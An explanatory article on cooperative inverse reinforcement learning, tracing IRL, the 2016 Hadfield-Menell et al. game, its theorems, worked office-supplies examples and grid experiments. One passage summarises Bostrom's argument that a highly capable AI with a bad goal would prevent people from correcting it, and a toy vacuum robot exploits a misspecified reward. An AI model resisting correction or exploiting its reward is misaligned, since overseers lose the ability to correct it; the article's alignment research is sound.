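# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: from NIPS 2016 to the 2020 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook

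## Reward functions and learning from demonstration before 2016

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing in advance what that person wants. The model is a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) offered the model as a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of making an AI system's actions serve what the people it works for actually want. All four worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and they presented the paper at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Researchers later renamed the model the "assistance game", and in 2020 it entered *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Stuart Russell and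 Peter Norvig from which many students first learn the field.

Few conference papers reach a standard textbook within four years, as "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" did. However, Stuart Russell co-wrote both the paper and the textbook, so its inclusion is weak evidence that the field as a whole had accepted the idea. Showing what researchers did with the model, and whether it changed how anyone trains AI systems, requires separate evidence. Judging any of this depends on knowing what tools existed before 2016 and what the model added to them.

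### Rewards, policies and beliefs

A Markov decision process is the standard description of a problem in which an agent makes a sequence of choices. One example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a single room. The *state* is the condition of the world at a given moment, which here is whether the floor is dirty or clean. The *actions* are what the robot can do, which is suck up dirt, wait, or tip dirt back out of its bag. A transition rule specifies the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "suck when the floor is dirty, wait when it is clean". The *reward function* assigns a number to each step. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1 received $t$ steps from now is worth $\gamma^t$ today. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of discounted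 rewards.

Suppose the designer awards 1 point each time the robot sucks up dirt, and sets $\gamma = 0.9$. A robot that cleans a dirty floor and then waits earns 1 point in all. A robot that cleans the floor, then keeps tipping the dirt out and cleaning it up again, earns $1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = 1/(1 - 0.81)$, or about 5.3 points. The optimal policy is therefore to repeat this cycle forever. Russell and Norvig described this fault in the 2010 edition of their textbook, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used it as an example of a reward that looks reasonable but is wrong.

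The toy version is easy to fix by awarding the point for every step that begins with a clean floor. Cleaning once and then waiting then earns 9 points, against about 4.7 for the dirt-dumping routine. The robot worked correctly under the first reward too, since it found the best policy for that reward. A designer can check a room with two states by hand, but this becomes impossible in a house, a hospital or a road network.

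If some of the dirt lies behind a closed door, the robot can no longer see everything that matters. It has to act on a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, which it revises by Bayes' rule after each observation. Such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The belief summarises everything useful in the past observations, so an optimal policy can use it as input in place of the whole history. Russell, in *Uncertain Learning Agents*, called partial observability perhaps the primary reason why intelligent agents need memory at all. Planning takes more computation in a POMDP because the agent has to consider all the beliefs it might hold, as well as the states of the world.

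The hidden part of a POMDP need not be dirt behind a door. It can be what a person wants.

### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. In 1998, Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* posed the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function it serves. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, he had several motives. One was that the reward functions of people and animals can't be observed directly, so inference might be the only way to find them. Another was that a machine learning a task from a demonstrator could use the demonstrator's reward as an intermediate step.

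Ng and Russell (2000) developed algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and identified what they called degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. More plausible rewards cause more serious problems. Suppose someone watches a vacuum robot clean a floor and stop. A reward for clean floors explains this, but so does a reward for clean floors with a penalty of 50 points for scratching the piano, if the robot never had occasion to go near the piano. Behaviour gives evidence only about the choices that came up, so two rewards that agree on all of those can disagree badly elsewhere.

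*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* chose among candidate rewards with heuristics that favour the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. The resulting problem can be solved efficiently by linear programming, but the heuristics add no evidence about which candidate is true. More evidence has to come from more situations. Amin, Jiang and Singh later studied a version in which the machine acts for a person in a sequence of tasks and receives a new demonstration each time it surprises that person by acting badly.

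There is a second gap, between what people want and what they do. As AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) stresses, nobody can get from a policy to a reward without assuming something about how the one relates to the other. The simplest assumption is that the person acts optimally. A softer and very common one is that the person is *Boltzmann-rational*, and chooses better actions more often, but not always:

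$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random. With two actions whose values differ by 1, $\beta = 2$ gives the better one about 88% of the time. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the learner assumes that the person does the task without considering who might be watching.

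Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can get far without identifying the true reward. Their example was motorway driving, in which a driver trades off following distance, speed, lane changes, distance from the kerb and many other factors. They wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify the reward for driving well, which is much harder than showing someone how to drive.

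Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists facts about the state, such as whether there is a collision or the car is in the middle lane, and the weights $w$ are unknown. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy, called its "feature expectations". If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, the learner's policy has a value within $\epsilon$ of the expert's for every weight vector of length at most 1. The learner can therefore perform nearly as well as the expert without knowing the true weights.

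Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reduces that distance by repeating two steps. It finds the weights under which the expert outperforms all the policies found so far by the largest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the set. It stops when the margin falls below $\epsilon$. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds this takes grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also bounded the number of demonstrations the learner needs.

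Abbeel and Ng (2004) stated that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function. This does no harm in imitation, where the learner does the expert's job in the expert's environment. It is a problem for a machine that has abilities the expert lacks, or that has to help the expert rather than replace them. Such a machine needs to know what the person would want in situations the person has never demonstrated, and the answer can depend on which candidate reward function it chooses.

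### The worry about wrong objectives

The story of the dirt-dumping robot has older precedents. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got exactly that. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote *Cybernetics*, raised the same problem for machines in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* published the next spring as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for scoring the games do not match what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

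From these cases Wiener concluded that people must make certain, before they start such a machine, that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues open their paper with a shortened version of the sentence, which omits his condition that the machine acts so fast and irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before the action is complete. A wrong purpose does less harm in a slow machine that people can switch off.

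The lines just before the famous sentence are less often quoted but at least as relevant. In them, Wiener expected bad results wherever two agencies foreign to each other try to achieve a common purpose without fully communicating about it. Stated mathematically, this situation is close to the 2016 cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry its most extreme form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a system far more capable than people, with a badly chosen final goal, would have reason to prevent anyone from correcting it, because correction would interfere with that goal. Wiener's condition would then hold because of the machine's own actions, whatever its speed. The argument depends on assumptions about how such systems would pursue goals, and no system in 2014 came close to testing them.

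### An assistant that does not know the goal

The earlier model closest to CIRL came from a group at Oregon State University and Indiana University. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) sought to develop a common theory of software that helps its user, from email sorters to aids for people with disabilities. Fern and colleagues had presented a first version at an AI conference in 2007. Fern and Tadepalli had introduced the theory's central object, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* at NIPS in 2010.

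In this model, a user picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The user and the assistant take turns acting. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the user does, but not the goal. It receives the same reward as the user, so it does well only by helping. The assistant's problem is therefore a POMDP in which the only hidden component is the goal, which stays fixed throughout the task.

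The assistant keeps a belief over goals and revises it each time the user acts. Suppose the user is equally likely to be making a cake or a soup, and that people reach for the flour first 8 times in 10 when making cake and 2 times in 10 when making soup. If the user takes the flour first, the probability of cake rises from 0.5 to $(0.5 \times 0.8)/(0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2) = 0.8$. To choose an action, the assistant scores every action under each possible goal and averages the scores, weighted by the goals' probabilities. If no action has a clearly higher average, it does nothing, which at least does no harm.

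This short cut treats the uncertainty as though it will vanish after one step, so it assigns no value to actions that only gather information. The group used it because, as they proved, finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete even in a world without randomness, which in practice makes large problems intractable. They also proved that, in a restricted class of problems where the user can ignore unhelpful actions without penalty, a short-sighted assistant's loss compared with one that knows the goal is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, a measure of the assistant's initial uncertainty.

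Fern and colleagues tried the method on twelve graduate students in computer science. In one test, the students crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch wood, food or gold. They had to open a door at every step, and the assistant tried to open the right one for them. The assistant cut the students' actions by 51% to 55%, depending on the version. Opening doors at random would have cut them by 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have cut them by 78%. In a simulated kitchen with eight recipes, the assistant cut actions by 54% to 64%. A third test used a simulated user and records of 810 real requests to open or save files among 226 folders. The average number of clicks was 1.23 with the assistant, 1.37 with an existing folder predictor and 2.6 with the Windows default.

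These are solid gains on small problems. In each problem, the designers listed the possible goals beforehand, and the method cannot discover a goal missing from that list.

The larger limitation is that the model takes the user's policy as a fixed table of how likely each action is, given the state and the goal. The assistant may refine its estimate of the table with experience, but the modelled user never reacts to being helped. Fern and colleagues wrote that their user is "oblivious to the presence and beliefs of the assistant", and they thought it would be interesting to relax this assumption if the problem stayed tractable. A real person who wants the gold and knows that the assistant is watching might open a door that leads only towards the gold, even if this takes an extra step, because the assistant will then open all the rest. With the hidden-goal model, the assistant can interpret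 such a move if it has seen it before, but it cannot work out that the move is worth making, because the model treats the human as part of the environment, like the doors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name this as the key difference from their own model, in which the human is a second decision-maker with a reason to teach.

### Russell and his co-authors by 2015

The four people who took that step already had most of the ideas it needed. Russell had posed the IRL problem and had written, with Norvig, the field's best-known textbook. Abbeel had made IRL into a practical method for learning from demonstration. Dragan worked on robots that move in ways that make their intentions clear to an onlooker. The hidden-goal model leaves out the same kind of signalling by the person. Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student at Berkeley.

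Russell had also begun to discuss objectives outside technical venues. In a November 2014 discussion on the website Edge, he explained the Midas problem in general terms. If a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective includes only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, which may be very bad for people who care about one of those others. In January 2015 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, that called for research to keep increasingly capable AI systems beneficial.

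The same month, in another short essay for Edge, he suggested IRL as a remedy. A domestic robot learns something about how much its owner values coffee just by watching the owner make it in the morning. He saw the large amount of recorded human behaviour available to learn from as a reason for optimism.

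## The 2016 paper's game and theorems

In their 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues returned to Russell's coffee example and found two faults in the simplest version of his plan, in which the robot infers the person's reward function and adopts it as its own.

One fault is easy to repair. People's behaviour in the morning often shows that they want coffee, and a robot that adopts this desire will want coffee for itself. The repair is to give the robot one fixed objective, to maximise reward for the person. Learning what the person wants then helps the robot pursue that objective without changing it.

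The other fault is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, but watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn how. The robot sees one quick route through the kitchen on a day when nothing went wrong. Someone who wanted the robot to make good coffee the next day would explain the steps, show it where the backup supplies are, and teach it what to do if the pot has been on the hot plate too long. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a cup under guidance, even if the first cups are bad. Plain IRL doesn't model this kind of teaching, questioning, or practice.

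### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the person a player. They define the game between the human, H, and the robot, R, by the tuple

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

The letter R stands for both the robot and the reward function, but the context always makes clear which is meant. The paper gives each term a concrete value in a small example where a robot helps a person make office supplies.

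| Term | Meaning | In the office-supplies game |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | the possible states of the world, which both players see | how many paperclips and staples H owns, and the round number |
| $A^H$ | H's actions | two staples, one of each, or two paperclips |
| $A^R$ | R's actions | 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| $T$ | the probability of each next state, given the state and both actions | the new items join the stock |
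| $\Theta$ | the possible reward parameters θ, which only H sees | every number from 0 to 1 |
| $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ | the reward both players receive | θ for each paperclip, 1 − θ for each staple |
| $P_0$ | the probability distribution over starting states and θ, which both players know | no stock, and every θ equally likely |
| $\gamma$ | the discount factor | 1, so later rewards count in full |

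The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn from $P_0$. Suppose θ = 0.7, so that a paperclip is worth 0.7 to H and a staple 0.3. Only H sees θ. In each round, both players look at the current state and choose their actions. They then see each other's actions and receive the same reward, and the world moves to its next state. In the office-supplies game, only H's action counts in the first round and only R's in the second. H makes two paperclips, worth 1.4. R sees this and makes 90 more, worth 63, and the game ends with a total of 64.4 for each player.

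R receives the reward but does not observe its value. Under the definition, R's policy can depend on the history of states and actions, but not on rewards. This restriction is essential to the problem, because if R could see that two paperclips had earned 1.4, it would know θ at once.

Because H and R share a payoff, H has an incentive to teach R about θ and R has an incentive to learn, though neither incentive is written into their objectives. Earlier research on optimal teaching had made efficient learning the goal itself. In a CIRL game, H teaches only as far as teaching increases the shared payoff, which matters in the office-supplies example.

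The shared payoff also distinguishes the model from the principal–agent problem, which economists use to study employers and employees. An employee has their own desires, and the employer looks for wages and bonuses that align those desires with the employer's. R has no desires of its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute all misalignment in AI to missing information, arguing that if people could characterise the correct reward function, they could program it into the machine. That is a strong premise. The game excludes a robot that pursues anything other than the person's reward, and it assumes that there is only one person, who knows θ exactly, and that θ never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the case of several people with competing objectives as an interesting extension.

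### Theorem 1: one coordinator in place of two players

The natural goal is to compute the optimal policy pair, the two policies that together earn the highest expected reward. For common-payoff games in general, this is a very hard problem, which computer scientists call a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. Each agent must act on its own local information, although its actions affect the result for all. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a 2014 paper, defines the problem for any finite set of agents, and the ordinary POMDP is the special case with one agent.

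In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) attributes the difficulty to beliefs about beliefs. If two players see different things, each has to estimate both what the other has seen and the other's estimate of them. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved that the finite-horizon problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time (NEXP), even for a small number of agents, a result they first presented in 2000. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. A running time of $2^{2^n}$ steps exceeds four billion when $n$ is 5.

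CIRL games avoid the worst of this because both players see almost everything. The proof uses a method from control theory. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) replaced a team of controllers with one imaginary coordinator who knows only what all of them know. Because the right action may depend on something only one controller has seen, the coordinator gives each controller a rule that maps what it has seen to an action.

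1. The coordinator looks at the public record, which consists of the states so far and both players' past actions. It does not see θ.
2. It gives R an action. It gives H a decision rule $v$, which lists one action for every possible θ.
3. H looks up the true θ in the rule and takes the action listed there. R takes the action it received.
4. Everybody sees H's action $a^H$. The coordinator strikes out every θ for which the rule lists a different action, and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

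$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta) \cdot \mathbf{1}[v(\theta) = a^H]$$

If θ in the office supplies example can only be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, the rule "two staples at 0.2, one of each at 0.5, two paperclips at 0.8" reveals θ completely after one action, while the rule "one of each, whatever θ is" reveals nothing. The coordinator treats teaching as part of an ordinary planning problem, weighing a rule's immediate reward against the later value of the information it reveals, just as an agent in a POMDP weighs an action that gathers information.

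The coordinator could be unsure only about the state of the world and θ, so by Theorem 1 every CIRL game has a corresponding single-agent POMDP with a hidden state space of size $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$. For an ordinary team of agents, the same construction gives a far larger state space. As *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) describes it, the coordinator's unknown state combines the state of the environment with the private histories of all the agents, and the number of possible histories multiplies with every step. An agent that receives one of four private signals in each round has more than a million possible histories after ten rounds. A CIRL game with 100 world states and ten possible rewards has 1,000 hidden states in every round.

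The printed theorem shows only that for any pair of policies in the game, some coordinator policy earns the same reward. Using the coordinator's solution in the game also requires that H and R be able to carry it out. The proof in Hadfield-Menell's thesis covers this too. The coordinator sees no private information, so H and R can each run a copy of it, and the two copies always agree. A conference reviewer, whose report NeurIPS published, had found the paper's proofs "a bit hand wavy" and asked for a formal definition of the coordinator's POMDP.

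An optimal policy in a POMDP needs only the current belief, and the coordinator's belief about θ is the same as R's because both are based on the public record. As a corollary, R has an optimal policy that depends only on the state and R's belief, and H has one that depends only on those two things and θ. H can work out R's current belief if each knows the other's policy.

The reduced problem can have a very large number of actions, because at each step the coordinator chooses one of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ decision rules for H along with one of R's $|A^R|$ actions. If H has three actions, three possible values of θ give 27 rules, and eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth, give 177,147. Since exact POMDP algorithms take time exponential in the number of actions, this approach can handle only very small games, as *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement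 Learning* (2018) pointed out before offering a faster method. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that the reduced problem "may still be very challenging", but claimed that it is significantly easier than a general Dec-POMDP and that it justifies approximate methods that track only R's belief.

### Theorem 2: act on the average

The remaining two theorems concern apprenticeship, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model as a CIRL game with a learning phase, in which H and R take turns, and a deployment phase, in which R acts alone. The office-supplies game is about the smallest possible case, with one action in each phase.

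Once deployment starts, R gets no more evidence about θ, though it may still be uncertain. By Theorem 2, R then does best by acting as though the mean of θ under its belief were the true value. When the reward is a weighted sum with weights θ, this follows because a plan's expected reward equals its reward under the mean θ, so the same plan maximizes both.

Suppose that H makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3, one staple and one paperclip when θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. R knows this policy and sees H make two staples. Its belief about θ becomes uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. R can then make 90 staples, worth 75 at θ = 1/6; 50 of each, worth 50; or 90 paperclips, worth 15. It makes the staples, which have the highest expected value given its belief.

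Acting on the mean makes R risk-neutral. Suppose the vacuum robot thinks there is a 0.1 probability that its owner minds scratches on the piano, which would carry a penalty of 50 points, and a 0.9 probability of no penalty. The average penalty is 5 points, so the robot will scratch the piano for any benefit above that. An owner with a valuable piano might dislike this, even though the arithmetic is correct.

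This result requires that R have nothing left to learn, since otherwise an action that brings information can be better than the one that looks best on average. It also requires that the mean of θ correspond to the mean reward function, as it does when the reward is linear in θ. If θ is instead the position of a target that is equally likely to be on the far left or the far right, the mean is a point in the middle, where there is no target. The general result, which goes back to earlier work on Bayesian IRL, uses the mean of the reward functions rather than the mean of θ.

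### Theorem 3: an expert's demonstration is not the best lesson

Demonstration by expert is the assumption, common in apprenticeship learning, that H takes whatever action earns the most immediate reward on her turn and ignores its effect on R's belief. R's *best response*, the policy that earns the most against this fixed behaviour, is to run IRL on the demonstration and then act on the mean of its resulting belief. Plain IRL is therefore R's half of a pair of policies in the CIRL game. Many other IRL algorithms are best responses to a different fixed policy for H, such as the Boltzmann-rational one. H may prefer to change her policy once she knows how R will react, in which case the pair is not an equilibrium.

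In the office-supplies game, an expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each if it is exactly 0.5. R's best response is to copy her on a larger scale, making 90 staples after two staples, 90 paperclips after two paperclips, and 50 of each after one of each.

When θ is 0.49, H very slightly prefers staples. If she acts as the expert would, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, and R makes 90 more, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, R takes her to be indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. Making one of each loses H 0.02 in her own round but gains her 4.1 in R's.

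More generally, a person who knows how R responds is choosing between three totals:

- 92 staples, worth $92(1-\theta)$
- 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is
- 92 paperclips, worth $92\theta$

The balanced choice beats the staples when $92(1-\theta) < 51$, which means θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446). It beats the paperclips when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554). Between these thresholds, H's best response is to make one of each, whereas an expert does so only at a single value of θ. This proves Theorem 3, which states that in some apprenticeship games, H's best response to a robot that expects H to act as an expert is to depart from the expert's policy. With $\pi^E$ for the expert's policy and br for the best response, this is written $\text{br}(\text{br}(\pi^E)) \neq \pi^E$.

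R has no reason to change its strategy in turn. When it sees one of each and knows H's thresholds, its belief is uniform between 41/92 and 51/92, with a mean of 0.5, so making 50 of each (worth 50) still beats making 90 of one kind (worth 45). When it sees two staples, the mean is about 0.22, and 90 staples are worth about 70, against 50 for the balanced batch. Neither player can gain by changing alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. Hadfield-Menell later adopted the name "pedagogic equilibrium" for such pairs in his thesis. In this game, R's equilibrium strategy is the same as its response to an expert. All of the improvement therefore comes from the change in H's strategy, and a robot that still runs plain IRL gets the full benefit.

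Teaching raises the expected total from 69 to about 69.27. An expert and her robot always end up with 92 items of the kind she prefers, worth 92 times the larger of θ and 1 − θ. The larger of the two averages 3/4 over all θ, so their expected total is 69. Teaching changes the total only when θ is between the thresholds. The gain rises from zero at each threshold to 51 − 46 = 5 at θ = 0.5, forming a triangle with height 5 and base 10/92. The expected gain is the triangle's area, 25/92.

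A robot that knew θ from the start would do best with the balanced batch when θ lies between 4/9 and 5/9, and H would not have to sacrifice anything to signal. The same method gives an area of 5/18, or about 0.28.

| Arrangement | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| R ignores the demonstration and always makes 50 of each | 51.50 |
| H makes one of each whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3 | 68.11 |
| H demonstrates as an expert | 69.00 |
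| H teaches, with thresholds 41/92 and 51/92 | 69.27 |
| R knows θ from the start | 69.28 |

So teaching raises the expected reward by about 0.4%. The example proves Theorem 3, which is only that such games exist, but it isn't evidence that expert demonstrations lose much reward. An expert's choice already shows which item she prefers, and learning this gives the robot 17.5 of the 17.8 points that separate a robot that learns nothing from one that knows everything. Teaching adds nearly all of the remaining 0.3 or so points. It makes a difference only in the 11% of cases where H is close to indifferent, and there it adds 2.5 points on average.

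The gain from teaching is also small partly because of the chosen numbers. If R could make 60 of each instead of 50, with everything else the same, the thresholds would move apart to 31/92 and 61/92 and the gain would be about 2.4, nine times as large. The value of teaching grows with the value of the options that an efficient demonstration would never lead R to choose.

H can also depart too far from expert behavior. With thresholds at 1/3 and 2/3, H conveys more than an expert does about whether she is nearly indifferent, but the pair gets less reward than with an expert because people with a clear preference now end up with a balanced batch.

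Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users of such systems to give demonstrations that teach, which breaks the software's assumption that users are simply performing the task. This does no harm in the office-supplies game, where R infers that a person's θ is exactly 0.5 when it is 0.49, but still acts correctly. In a larger task, a robot that mistakes teaching for ordinary performance could draw a wrong conclusion, and the researchers noted that wrong assumptions about users are a notorious source of software bugs.

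### A rule for teaching a robot that runs IRL

H and R have three actions each, so all the possibilities are easy to compare. For larger tasks, the paper approximates H's best response when R runs IRL and the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in Abbeel and Ng's motorway driving example. Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching result, together with Theorem 2, implies that R's best policy in deployment reproduces the feature totals from the demonstration, so H can influence R's behaviour by choosing which totals to demonstrate.

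The method has two steps. H first computes $\phi_\theta$, the feature totals that R would expect to see from someone whose true reward parameters are θ. She then picks the demonstration, a trajectory τ with feature totals $\phi(\tau)$, by the rule

$$\tau^H \leftarrow \arg\max_\tau \; \phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta \, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

The first term is the reward the demonstration itself earns. The second is a penalty, weighted by η, for showing R totals that differ from the target. When η is 0, the rule yields an expert demonstration. A larger η makes H give up more reward to teach R more clearly.

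For example, suppose a grid has two good spots, A and B, worth 1 and 0.8 for each step spent there. H has ten steps, and walking takes no time. The best single trajectory spends all ten steps at A and earns 10, but R learns nothing about B from it. Suppose also that R expects people to act somewhat randomly, and so would expect a person with these preferences to spend six steps at A and four at B. Staying at A differs from this by four steps at each spot, a squared distance of 32. With η = 0.2, it scores 10 − 6.4 = 3.6. Spending six steps at A and four at B earns only 9.2 but has no penalty, which gives it the highest score of any split. H visits both spots, and R learns that both are good. In the paper's grid experiments, simulated demonstrators that used the rule taught the robot better than simulated experts did.

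R interprets one demonstration as a sample from a distribution of behaviour. The single best trajectory is a poor summary of that distribution, so H uses the rule to correct for this. Ideally, H would minimise regret, the reward that R will lose by acting on its inferred θ instead of the true one, but computing regret for every candidate trajectory takes a lot of computation. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses the squared distance as a stand-in in its experiments and chooses η by cross-validation, which means trying several values on held-out cases.

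The rule also requires a lot of H, though a simulated person can do all of it. She has to know her own reward as a list of weights, know which IRL algorithm R runs, and calculate the behavior that algorithm would predict from her.

### Two players who have not agreed

An optimal policy pair, in the paper's words, is the best that H and R can do "if they can coordinate perfectly before H observes θ". Computing an optimal pair does not necessarily solve the game, because several pairs may be equally good, and each player then has to guess which one the other is using. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this coordination problem to future work.

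Hadfield-Menell returned to it in his thesis with an example about lava. A person demonstrates how to cross ground without lava, where several routes are equally good. Half of all people like lava and half hate it equally strongly, but their preferences are otherwise the same. Later, the robot must choose on its own between a place with lava and a place without.

If the person picks among the good routes at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and has to toss a coin. The person has no reason to do otherwise, since the robot attaches no meaning to the route. The two policies are best responses to each other, so they form an equilibrium, though a poor one. If both players had a convention in which the left-hand route means "I like lava" and the right-hand route means "I hate it", the robot would always choose correctly, and the person wouldn't have to take a worse route. The opposite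 convention would work just as well, and the rules of the game don't favour either one. But if the person uses one convention and the robot uses the other, the robot chooses the wrong place every time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

The same gap exists in the wider theory of games with a common payoff. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) classes the coordinator construction as an exact reduction, backed by a theorem that it preserves both the value and the solutions. He warns that treating a common-payoff game as a single decision problem over joint actions is correct for a central planner but not for players who learn independently. The single problem keeps the best achievable value but loses the information about which of several best joint actions each player will select.

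Designers can program two robots with the same convention, but one of the players in a CIRL game is a person, which makes the gap harder to close. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that the reduction's centralised computation assumes that "we can effectively program both actors" to follow an agreed policy, and that this may not be feasible. They thought the computed policies might still help to train people to be better teachers. Five years later, Hadfield-Menell wrote more bluntly in his thesis that nobody can plan on H's behalf and that designers can at best influence people's behaviour indirectly.

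The paper ends by returning to Wiener's warning about the purpose put into the machine. Its four authors believed the best solution was to put in no specific purpose and instead design machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". Their theorems describe the best pair of policies and how to compute it, but they do not prove such convergence. They also leave open how a person and a robot who start without an agreement would arrive at that pair. The authors called this problem equilibrium acquisition and named it as an important topic for future research.

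## Experiments, peer review and reception at NIPS 2016

In the office-supplies game, teaching raises the expected reward by only about 0.4%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a far bigger gain from teaching in a larger task, where a simulated robot moves around a grid on which some places are worth more than others. For the first half of the time, H steers the robot while R watches. R then takes over from a random square and tries to earn as much reward as it can.

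The reward is a weighted sum of features, as in Abbeel and Ng's driving example. Each feature is highest at one point in the grid and fades with distance. Both players know where these points are, but only H knows the weights. The researchers drew the weights at random between −1 and 1, so a point can be worth seeking or avoiding. R estimates the weights with maximum-entropy IRL, a 2008 algorithm that assumes a Boltzmann-rational person who chooses among whole routes instead of single actions.

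H was a program too. No person took part in any of the paper's experiments.

One version of H was an expert who earned as much reward as she could in her own half of the game. On the paper's sample map, she goes straight to the best place and stays there, so R learns where that place is and little else. The other version of H follows the teaching rule and visits both good areas, and R ends up with a much more accurate map of the rewards.

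The group ran both versions with 3 features and with 10, on the same 500 random sets of weights, and compared them on three measures. The main one was regret, the reward that R's wrong estimate costs. Another, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the routes R would expect from a person with the estimated weights and from a person with the true ones, and equals zero if the two match. The last was the distance between the estimated and the true rewards. Hadfield-Menell's thesis lists the results, on which lower is better:

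| Measure | Expert, 3 features | Instructive, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Instructive, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| KL divergence | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance from true rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

The three measures agreed only loosely (Cronbach's α, an index of how closely measures move together, was 0.47), so the researchers ran a separate analysis of variance for each. The F statistic, which compares the variation explained by the choice of demonstrator with the variation left over, exceeded 962 on every measure. A value near 1 would mean no effect.

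With 500 simulated runs on matched rewards, a large F-statistic is easy to get, so the effect sizes in the table are more informative. Teaching reduced regret by 98% with 3 features and by 73% with 10. In the 10-feature case, R's estimate of the rewards was barely more accurate than after an expert demonstration, but R can act well on a poor estimate if the errors don't affect its choices.

The effect of the number of features is less clear. In the published paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that the gap between the two demonstrators was wider with 3 features, at least on the KL divergence and the distance measure, and concluded that 3 features are easier to teach. In a preprint version, they had claimed that the gap was especially large with 10, because R learns more from an instructive route when there is more to learn. The regret figures hardly support either claim, since the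 gap is 11.1 with 3 features and 11.8 with 10.

### How rational should the robot expect people to be?

The parameter λ in maximum-entropy IRL plays the same role as β in the Boltzmann formula. The group varied λ and found that regret after an instructive demonstration was lowest at intermediate values.

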